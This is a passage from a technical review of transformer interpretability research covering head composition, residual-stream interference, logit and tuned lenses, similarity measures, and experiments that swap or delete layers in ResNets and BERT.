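into up to 64 components that each read along one direction $v_i$ and write along one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. They then scored the components separately. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above that head's average for the connection to the mover head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and the duplicate-token head fed them mainly through two.

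To test whether these channels matter, *Talking Heads* deleted the best-matching component from one inhibition head at a time. This generally reduced the mover head's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" by 7–14%, though for one of the four inhibition heads the deletion had little effect on its own. *Talking Heads* also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its component's write direction. A large positive multiple made the mover head avoid one of the two names, and a large negative multiple made it avoid the other. Which name it avoided depended on their order in the sentence, not on the names themselves. The channel thus carries a position in a list, and the same signal works for any pair of names.

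The method found no dominant component in the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. Wang, however, found that the plain score for whole heads ranks that same previous-token head as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head in GPT-2 small. Both results can hold if the channel between the heads uses many directions. An inhibition head needs only one or two directions to indicate which of a few items to avoid, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. Such a signal would raise the whole head's score without any one component standing out. Neither paper tests this explanation.

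Wang also extended the score from selected heads to every possible pair of writer and reader, including neurons, embeddings and unembeddings, in seven models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of each model's head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below chance. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored higher than chance and 34% lower, while for value composition 25% scored higher and 65% lower. Before training, nearly all pairs were at chance. After training, many heads write along directions that particular later heads read less than they would read random ones.

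Strong connections also span many layers. In GPT-2 small, the median distance between the heads of a strongly connected pair was five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. When Wang grouped the heads by their connections, one group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence. The median for random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers, was 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. So Wang used the weights to find heads that matter for induction but that earlier tests had missed.

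Another of Wang's experiments is less convincing. Deleting two directions that many heads share removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, while deleting random pairs of directions had almost no effect. But deleting the shared directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. At the upper end, the deletion therefore left the model almost unable to predict text, so the drop in copying is weak evidence about induction in particular.

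*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that compose most strongly with a given head, also in GPT-2 small. Previous-token heads appeared among the inputs of induction heads in 98% of cases, and inhibition heads appeared among the inputs of mover heads in every case, both with a median rank of 4. When the ranking included the first layer, two duplicate-token heads were at or near the top almost every time. The same happened on a control version of the task, because these heads write at every position, so their high rank is not evidence that the circuit uses them for this task.

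### Too many writers for the available dimensions

Whether a later component can pick out a signal also depends on what else is in the stream. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions. The model's 12 MLPs contain 36,864 neurons, each with its own write direction, and its 144 heads can write along as many as 9,216 more. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per stream dimension have already written to the stream, and about as many have yet to read from it.

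Superposition relies on nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension of the residual stream. The interference between signals along these directions depends on how many components write to the stream at once.

Suppose a reader uses a direction of length one, and its intended writer adds exactly that vector, so that the signal has size 1. Let $k$ other components each add a vector of length one in a random direction. The dot product of each with the reader's direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. If the writers are independent, their variances add, and the total interference has a standard deviation of

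$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{768}}.$$

Now give the reader a threshold of 0.5, halfway between no signal and the full signal. The last column shows how often interference alone would exceed it:

| Other active writers | Typical interference | False responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 33% |

With 50 active writers, the reader can detect fairly reliably whether its signal is present, but with 1,000 the typical interference is larger than the signal. A wider stream reduces the interference, so in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions 1,000 writers would produce interference of only 0.29.

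Trained directions aren't random, so these figures are only a baseline. Training can give perpendicular directions to signals that often occur together and overlapping directions to signals that rarely do. It can also move a writer's directions away from readers that don't use its output. The many head pairs that Wang found below chance look like a result of this, though it isn't clear from the study why they are so common in value composition. The below-chance pairs appeared later in training than the strong connections. In two Pythia models, 61–84% of the query and key pairs were above chance after 1,000 steps and none were below it.

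Erasure can reduce interference further, because only writes that remain in the stream add to it. If "memory management" components like those described earlier cancelled 950 of the 1,000 writes before the reader's layer, the interference would fall from 1.14 to about 0.25. How much erasure large models do is unknown.

The composition score also does not account for erasure. Suppose a writer adds $s\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ has length one and $s$ is positive, and a neuron in the next layer reads along $w$ and writes $-w$. A later reader that also uses $w$ receives $s - s = 0$, yet its virtual weight and composition score with the writer are both still 1. Both are computed only from the matrices of the writer and the reader, so they describe the direct path between the two and leave out what the layers in between do to the signal.

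Even an intact channel has limited capacity. *Talking Heads* gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated all but one of them in a different order, and had the model name the missing one. Varying the outputs of the strongest components of three inhibition heads shifted the mover head's attention from one list item to another. Each item had its own region in the three-dimensional space of those outputs. The regions became smaller as the list grew, and they began to break up at around nine or ten items.

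The model also used its available space poorly. When the researchers set the three components to values in the region for the correct item, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, the same as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. These improvements show that part of the model's difficulty was in producing the right signal rather than reading it. But the gains were smaller for longer lists, which is consistent with a channel running out of capacity.

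### Strong virtual weights that do nothing

In the examples so far, researchers already knew what a circuit did or tested its heads by removing them. Virtual weights alone can mislead, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and a 4,096-token vocabulary. The model has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features, which are learned directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They then computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

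This model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But its largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues use the term *interference weights* for connections between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

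Bad connections arise because the stream is narrow. The direct path from input tokens to logits has 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, almost 17 million. All of them come from two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each virtual weight separately. A change that strengthens a useful connection also alters many others, and correcting a bad one does little to improve the model if other parts outweigh it. For example, other paths push "utions" down so far that it hardly ever affects the prediction.

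Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight to separate useful weights from interference. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how far the model's output probabilities would move without it, measured as KL divergence. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss would rise without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list and "E" rose to second place.

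Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. The largest ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful, and pointed to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

The model also learned a case of cancellation during training. One feature activates at line breaks in computer code. It distinguishes them from other whitespace through strongly negative direct connections from the other whitespace tokens. Its largest positive virtual weights on the direct path come from positions in the text, but a second path, through attention, carries position information to the feature with nearly the opposite effect. When Turner and colleagues plotted the two inputs against each other, the slope was −0.993, so their sum was nearly constant. The direct weights alone would therefore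 wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

Most of the virtual weights could be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every stage. Still, roughly half of a random sample were helpful on average, many only slightly. Writing out every connection had also expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights, so tens of millions remain to be interpreted even after pruning.

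These measurements take a lot of computation even for a model this small, so there is no comparable account of a large one. Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights between pairs of features that were never active together in millions of tokens. These weights have no effect on such text, however large they are. The researchers suspected interference, but they hadn't measured how the weights affected the model's predictions.

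There is some evidence that strong connections between neurons carry signals. In GPT-2 small, Wang counted 140,927 pairs in which the earlier neuron's write direction and the later one's read direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This correlation doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other, because both may be responding to the same earlier component. Testing that would require removing the first neuron's contribution from only the second neuron's input and checking whether the second neuron's activity changes.

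## Do early and late layers write in the same code?

If layers share a code, a detector fitted to the stream at one depth should also work at another. Every language model's unembedding contains thousands of such detectors, which are vectors that training has fitted to the stream after the last layer. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the stream after every layer, a method that became known as the *logit lens*.

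Let $x_\ell$ be the stream after layer $\ell$, $F_k$ the whole update of layer $k$, and $W_U$ the unembedding. The model computes its logits as

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(x_{k-1})\Big),$$

and the logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell).$$

The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, these readouts approach the final prediction fairly steadily with depth, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). So some layers well before the last must be writing the upcoming token along directions that the unembedding reads. The readouts are much worse in other models. On a sample passage, GPT-Neo 2.7B produced no interpretable readouts before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top readout in more than half of the layers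 was often the token the model had just received rather than a plausible next token.

The logit lens can give a bad readout of an earlier layer even when early and late layers use the same code. The stream may not contain a next-token prediction yet. The later layers may also add the same vector to every stream. Suppose one token's logit is the first number in the stream and another's is the second, and the last few layers always add (2, 0). If the stream is (3, 4) before those layers, the logit lens predicts the second token there, but the stream ends as (5, 4), so the model predicts the first.

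This kind of constant error is large. Belrose and colleagues averaged GPT-Neo 2.7B's readouts over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. For most layers, the KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which were trained separately and differ in size by a factor of 75.

### A translator for each layer

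The *tuned lens* adds a correction before the unembedding:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell\,x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate or stretch the stream. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. They train one for each layer to match the model's final probabilities, leaving the model unchanged. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the translated readouts predicted text much better than the logit lens and were far less biased.

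A translator can improve an early layer's readout by correcting for a change of code between layers or by doing some of the later layers' work, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the code drifts with depth. Suppose layer 10 marks a plural subject along $u$, and a late layer responds to that mark by raising the logit of "are". A matrix that maps $u$ to the unembedding direction for "are" will improve the readout at layer 10, even if both layers use $u$ to represent plural subjects.

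*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports an example of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". From 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards, the tuned lens gave "red", and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all.

They also compared the two lenses in the first third of the model. The tuned lens predicted the output better there, but its matrix hardly changed the stream, and without the constant $b_\ell$ its readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. A constant is the same for every text, so the improvement didn't depend on the content of the stream and isn't evidence that the code drifts. The matrix's small effect isn't evidence of a stable code either. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity,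 which changes nothing, and penalise departures from it, so a matrix would also stay there if the early stream held little that could help predict the next token.

A better test of drift is to use a translator at the wrong layer. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest rise in loss. The rise was larger for pairs of layers whose streams varied along different directions, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the rise in loss and the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices. The covariance matrices became less alike as the distance between layers grew. Belrose and colleagues saw this pattern only after removing two dimensions with extremely large values, which first appear at layer 4.

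The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer. This makes the logit lens a poor test of whether middle layers use the same code, because it compares them all with the final layer, which differs most. Two middle layers could use the same direction for a feature and both give unreadable results.

### Correcting for what later layers do

Gurnee and colleagues take a different approach to the correction. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to the stream at one depth affects the stream at the end. It replaces the trained matrix with an average of derivatives,

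$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $t$ is the token position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts.

Within a single position, this derivative is the identity matrix plus whatever the later layers add in response to the change. The identity matrix is there because the skip connections carry the change to the end unaltered. If the later layers add nothing in response, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are the same.

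The neuron from an earlier section that reads along (1, 0) and writes (−1, 1) shows the difference. It turns a stream of (3, 0) into (0, 3). Suppose a token's logit is the second number in the final stream. Before the neuron, the logit lens gives that token a score of 0. For positive inputs, the derivative is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the Jacobian lens reads along (1, 1) and gives a score of 3, which is also the token's final logit. It finds the feature before the neuron has moved it.

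The two lenses agreed closely in the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5 but diverged in earlier ones. On the "Mars" prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it returned only meaningless word fragments. Over the last 40% of the model's depth, the stream seems to hold concepts such as "Mars" close to the directions the unembedding uses to read out those words, even when the model isn't about to output them. At earlier depths, the concepts lie along other directions.

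The Jacobian lens's directions also matter more to the model's computation. On prompts that need an intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the direction for that step's concept from the stream. Deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting either of the other lenses' directions. Belrose and colleagues had found that directions with a strong influence on the tuned lens also tend to influence the model strongly. The tuned lens therefore picks up more than correlations, but it appears to miss much of the intermediate computation.

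None of the lenses gives meaningful readouts in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The early layers may not yet have formed concepts that correspond to words, or they may encode those concepts in a way that an average derivative can't capture. Gurnee and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

### What similarity scores measure

We can also compare the streams at two depths directly, without looking for any particular information in them. The usual measure is the cosine similarity used earlier, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

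Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, compared the residual stream's states at neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average vector. The states were fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

This is weak evidence for a shared code, because neighbouring states share most of their sum. Suppose a layer adds a vector half as long as the stream and perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after is

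$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89,$$

whatever the new vector means and whatever code it uses. A high score can even hide a complete change of direction for one feature. If a layer turns (10, 3, 0) into (10, 0, 3), the feature in the second place has moved to the third, yet the similarity is still 100/109, or about 0.92.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors instead of two single ones. Take the same $n$ items at two depths, subtract the average at each depth, and write the results as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. The entries of $XX^\top$ are the dot products between all pairs of items at the first depth. In its common linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products:

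$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. A high score means that items close together at one depth are also close together at the other. It doesn't mean that they lie in the same directions, because a rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. Three items and a quarter-turn are enough to show this:

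| Item | First depth | Second depth | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

The CKA score is 1, even though every item has turned by 90 degrees and a component reading along a fixed direction would misread all three. The code can therefore change between two depths even when their CKA score is high. A low score is more informative because a rotation alone cannot produce it.

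Gurnee and colleagues computed CKA for the Jacobian lens's vectors, one per vocabulary token at each layer. The layers of Sonnet 4.5 fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a small group at the end. The transitions were more gradual in some other models, and the researchers caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. The blocks describe how the lens's vectors relate to each other, not the residual streams.

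Other measurements suggest that directions turn even within the middle block. The logit lens uses the same vectors at every depth, so it can serve as a fixed reference. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the average cosine similarity between a token's Jacobian-lens vector and its logit-lens vector rose from near zero to around 0.7, which means the angle between them fell from about 90 degrees to about 45. A typical token's Jacobian-lens vector must therefore turn by at least about 45 degrees within a fifth of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens itself may cause part of this apparent turn, because its averages become more reliable closer to the output.

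One experiment supports the boundary near layer 38 without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the stream moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one of the two and jumped to the other at a threshold. Components after that depth therefore receive a nearly unambiguous country instead of the blend that earlier components receive.

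### Following individual features

The comparisons so far use whole streams or the directions for output tokens. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, can track other kinds of features. It learns a list of directions and approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. The list can be much longer than the number of dimensions because of superposition.

Researchers usually train one autoencoder per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 5 is also present at layer 10. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the streams after every layer, mainly in the Pythia models. It approximates each vector as

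$$x_\ell \approx b + \sum_{i \in S_\ell} h_{i,\ell}\, d_i,$$

where $S_\ell$ contains the 32 most active entries in the list (called latents) and $h_{i,\ell}$ is the strength of latent $i$. The directions $d_i$ are the same at all depths. If a layer writes a feature and the skip connections carry it forward, its latent should switch on at that layer and stay on.

On a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer. But over 10 million tokens, most were active at several layers, because the layer at which a given latent was active differed from token to token.

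Lawson and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over the layers. If a latent is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 5 for another, with equal strength, the variance of its layer number is zero for each token but 2.25 for the two together. In the models they tested, a latent's variance over all tokens averaged 54–88% of the variance for all latents combined. This figure would be zero if every latent were active at only one layer. A latent's variance on a single token averaged only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens.

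The spread over tokens is evidence that the layers at least partly share a code, because the same directions are useful at different depths. The spread also grew when the researchers added more latents, so a shortage of latents probably didn't cause the sharing.

A latent's short activity on any one token is harder to interpret. A later component may have erased the feature. The feature may also still be present, but its latent may have dropped out of the top 32 because the autoencoder rescales each vector to a standard size and later layers add larger updates. Or the model may have moved the information to another direction, which the autoencoder would represent with a different latent.

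Lawson and colleagues tested whether the code merely changes coordinates with depth by first passing each layer's residual stream through a tuned-lens translator. If so, the translators should have aligned the layers, and latents should have stayed active across more of them. This happened only modestly on single prompts, and the spread over many tokens fell to 37–41%. This is some evidence against a simple change of coordinates. But the translators are trained only to predict the next token, so they may not align features that have little to do with that prediction. If they mostly add a constant in the early layers, as they do in Sonnet 4.5, they would align almost nothing there.

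Both figures are averages, so they don't show how many features keep one direction, turn gradually or exist at a single depth. The analysis also misses some of what the layers write, because the autoencoder is imperfect. Replacing a layer's stream with the autoencoder's approximation raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 nats in the Pythia models.

Other designs let a feature's direction change with depth. A crosscoder describes the streams at several layers with one set of features, but gives each feature a separate direction at every layer. A cross-layer transcoder does something similar for MLPs. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and has a separate write direction for each layer it contributes to. A feature in these models can therefore span ten layers without using a shared code, so testing for one requires comparing its ten directions. Lawson and colleagues first tried a related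 design that joins the streams from all layers into one long vector. They gave it up because each feature has a single strength for the whole network, so one can't see at which layers it switches on or off.

### Later layers write larger vectors

Even if two layers write a feature along the same direction, they may not write it at the same scale. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, put figures on the growth in the stream's length mentioned earlier. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total:

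$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9.$$

Because of normalisation, layer 41 has to write a vector almost five times as long as layer 5's to take up the same share of what the next component reads. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the stream vector became shorter over part of the model's depth instead of growing.

The larger updates seem to come at least partly from the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices that attention heads write through grew with depth at about the same rate as the heads' actual updates. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a fixed size to the MLPs, the outputs also grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. The scale of a layer's writes therefore depends on its depth, which matters for experiments that move a layer to another depth.

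Their favoured explanation is that overshadowing an old feature is easier than deleting it. Suppose a feature has size 3, so a component has to write −3 to remove it. The component reads the stream after normalisation, which might divide by 10 in one text and by 20 in another, so it receives 0.3 or 0.15. It would need to multiply by 10 in the first text and by 20 in the second, but its weights are fixed. Writing new features at a larger scale avoids the problem, because normalisation then shrinks the old ones.

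This argument makes exact deletion difficult, but it still allows the "memory management" described earlier. If a component's weights are set for a factor of 10 and the true factor is 11, the component still removes about 91% of the feature. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the models with shrinking streams may have learned to predict the factor. The first token of a text fits this idea too. It can't attend to anything before it, so its stream is nearly the same every time, and the stream's length follows an irregular curve instead of growing steadily.

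GPT-2 XL's layers must write partly along the direction in which the stream already points, because updates of the observed size would make the stream grow far more slowly if each were perpendicular to it. The layers might be strengthening features already present, which would require a shared code for those features. But they might also be adding to a component that is the same for every token and carries no information.

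### One writer, many readers

A code could change gradually with depth and still be shared by many components at any one depth. Gurnee and colleagues had this kind of sharing in mind when they looked for a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a limited store of information that many specialised brain processes can use. Their motivation was similar to the earlier argument for a shared code, that many components can read a result written once, but the evidence for this kind of sharing is less direct.

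One experiment tested whether MLPs respond more strongly to the Jacobian lens's vectors than to other directions. It scaled each vector to length one, fed it to the next layer's MLP, and measured the length of the output. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the response was about the same as for random directions. In the middle layers, it was roughly ten times as large. The response to the directions in which individual neurons write stayed close to the random level throughout the model.

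Some of this difference follows from the method. The lens picks out directions that have a large average effect on the final output, so later components almost certainly respond to them. The test also feeds each vector to the MLP alone, without the rest of the stream. A strong response shows that many neurons are sensitive to a direction, but not that they all use it for the same information.

An experiment on concepts is more persuasive. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the stream while the model prepared to talk about a concept, and split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 of the lens's vectors and a remainder. The combination made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced the chosen concept with another. Making the replacement in the small part brought the new concept into the model's top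 five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made it in the remainder at the same strength.

So most of what the stream holds about a concept is in a form that the model doesn't use to name it. The same information can also exist in more than one form. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top readouts. "Past" did appear when the question before the same passage asked about its tense. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store a person's name or traits in one format while a text is discussing that person and in another once the text has moved on. Only the first format was available for answering explicit questions.

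The shared format makes up only a small part of the stream. At any position and depth in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's vectors were active above chance, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the stream's variance. The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name, so the true share could be larger.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, tested more directly whether several operations use one code. They gave a model a text describing, for example, a set of relations or the state of a small program, and saved the stream at a chosen layer. They chose an operation, such as comparing two items, inverting a relation or updating a value, only after saving the stream, so the stream couldn't have been prepared for that particular operation. They recorded the model's output probabilities for many operations and trained small encoders to compress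 the stream while preserving those probabilities.

The encoders had four designs:

| Design | How it compresses the stream |
|---|---|
| Shared | one code for all operations |
| Local | a separate code for each operation |
| Mixture | a blend of shared and separate codes, depending on the operation |
| Distributed | a code spread over several parts, with no central one |

Ma and colleagues compared the designs by description length, which counts both an encoder's errors on new data and the information needed to describe the encoder, so lower is better. They split the data into 20 blocks and tested each encoder on a block after training it only on the earlier ones. The Shared design had the lowest description length in both models they studied in detail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 1.292 nats and the next best design, Local, scored 1.508, a difference of 0.216 (95% confidence interval 0.161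 to 0.278). In Llama-3-8B, Shared scored 0.294 nats lower than Local (0.208 to 0.391).

All four designs preserved the output probabilities about equally well, so a shared code is enough for the operations tested. The gain comes from a shared code being shorter to describe than separate ones. But the Shared encoder keeps up to 64 numbers, which leaves room for several private codes side by side. In the five-number network from an earlier section, an encoder that copied places 2 and 3 would work for both readers and count as Shared, even though the numbers they read have none in common.

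Ma and colleagues tested whether the model uses the code by moving it from one text's stream into another's. The output changed as intended in 91% of cases with the Shared code and 72% with Local codes. Blocking the paths they had identified from the code to later components removed about 75% of the effect, while blocking comparable paths removed 15%. These results make it unlikely that the encoder found something the model doesn't use. They don't rule out private codes, because moving the whole code would also move any private codes within it.

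The researchers also tested their method on 16 small transformers they had trained, four for each design, whose internal organisation they knew. It identified 14 correctly but mislabelled two of the four Local networks, one as Shared and the other as Mixture. The errors matter because Local was the closest competitor in both language models.

The study examined residual streams at selected layers, so its result applies to different components that read the same state. It didn't test whether a component twenty layers later could use the same code.

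## What happens when layers are swapped, skipped or reordered?

The lenses and similarity scores leave a model as it is and examine its stream. Running a trained model with its layers rearranged tests more directly whether a layer can use a stream unlike those it received in training. Let $x$ be the stream that reaches two neighbouring layers, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be their updates. The usual changes have these results:

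| Change | Stream after the two layers |
|---|---|
| None | $x + F_1(x) + F_2(x + F_1(x))$ |
| Swap | $x + F_2(x) + F_1(x + F_2(x))$ |
| Deletion of layer 1 | $x + F_2(x)$ |
| Replacement of layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 | $x + F_1(x) + F_1(x + F_1(x))$ |
| Both layers in parallel | $x + F_1(x) + F_2(x)$ |

Swapping two layers keeps both but changes the input each one receives, while deleting a layer removes its update to the residual stream. The weights stay the same unless researchers retrain the model afterwards.

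Some reorderings depart much further from the trained order than others. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing every pair of layers:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the trained order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for the trained layer order, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random orders. Swapping two neighbouring layers reverses the order of only one pair. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so this lowers tau only to 0.996. Swapping two layers that are $d$ positions apart reverses $2d - 1$ pairs.

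### Image networks

The first experiments of this kind used ResNets, image-recognition networks with skip connections that were introduced in 2015. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a ResNet with 54 blocks to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution raised the error modestly. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, and found that deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance.

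When Veit and colleagues deleted several ResNet blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. The full network misclassified about 6% of images, and with ten blocks deleted it misclassified around 20%. They call this a slight drop in performance, although the error had more than tripled. After twenty deletions, performance was far worse.

They also reordered the network by swapping random pairs of blocks, except those that change the resolution, so some late blocks ran before early ones. The error again rose smoothly as the new order became less like the original, as measured by Kendall's tau.

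To explain these results, Veit and colleagues expand the network's equation. For three blocks with input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

Information can go through each block of a ResNet or bypass it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path.

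Short paths survive deletion best. If we delete $d$ of $n$ blocks, the share of paths through exactly $x$ blocks that remains is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks, but only 1.5% of those through 17. Veit and colleagues found that almost all the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. They also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, and it reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

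The path count doesn't predict how much damage a deletion does. Each block is nonlinear, so $f_3$ applied to a sum isn't the sum of separate contributions from each path.

### Two BERT studies that seem to disagree

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Users normally adapt it to a task by fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Like the original transformer, it normalises the stream itself after every block.

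In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 80.14% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by about 2% on average. With 983 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between individual swaps could be due to chance.

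They then tried all 66 possible swaps of two layers. Accuracy generally fell as the layers got further apart, but the trend reversed at the longest distances. Accuracy was 70% with layers 1 and 12 swapped and 62% with layers 1 and 11 swapped. Only three of the swaps involve layers ten or eleven apart, so there is little evidence for this reversal.

To test larger disturbances, Zhao and colleagues kept $k$ randomly chosen layers in place and shuffled the rest, making 100 models for each value of $k$. Median accuracy fell steadily as fewer layers stayed in place, but it reached chance only when $k$ was 3 or less. Even then, many models scored well above chance.

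Three more rounds of fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy. When at least five layers had stayed in place, some shuffled models matched or exceeded the original accuracy. This took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with over a million in BERT's original training. Filling all 12 positions with copies of a single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Fine-tuning improved these models too, most of all when the copied layer was one of layers 2 to 5.

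Zhao and colleagues also compared small image networks with and without skip connections. Without them, swapping two neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to chance, even with layer normalisation. With skip connections, the same swaps barely reduced accuracy.

A slightly earlier study seems to contradict the BERT results. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled all 12 layers of BERT before fine-tuning the whole model on 5,000 examples of one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of a film review, deciding whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question, or deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Averaged over ten random orders, the shuffled models did only slightly better than a network whose layers had started from random weights.

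The order still mattered among the shuffled models. An order that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tamkin and colleagues did not deliberately keep any layer in place, and with so few fixed layers, Zhao and colleagues' median model also performed at chance before they fine-tuned it again. Tamkin and colleagues also report an average, which can be low even if a few layer orders work well.

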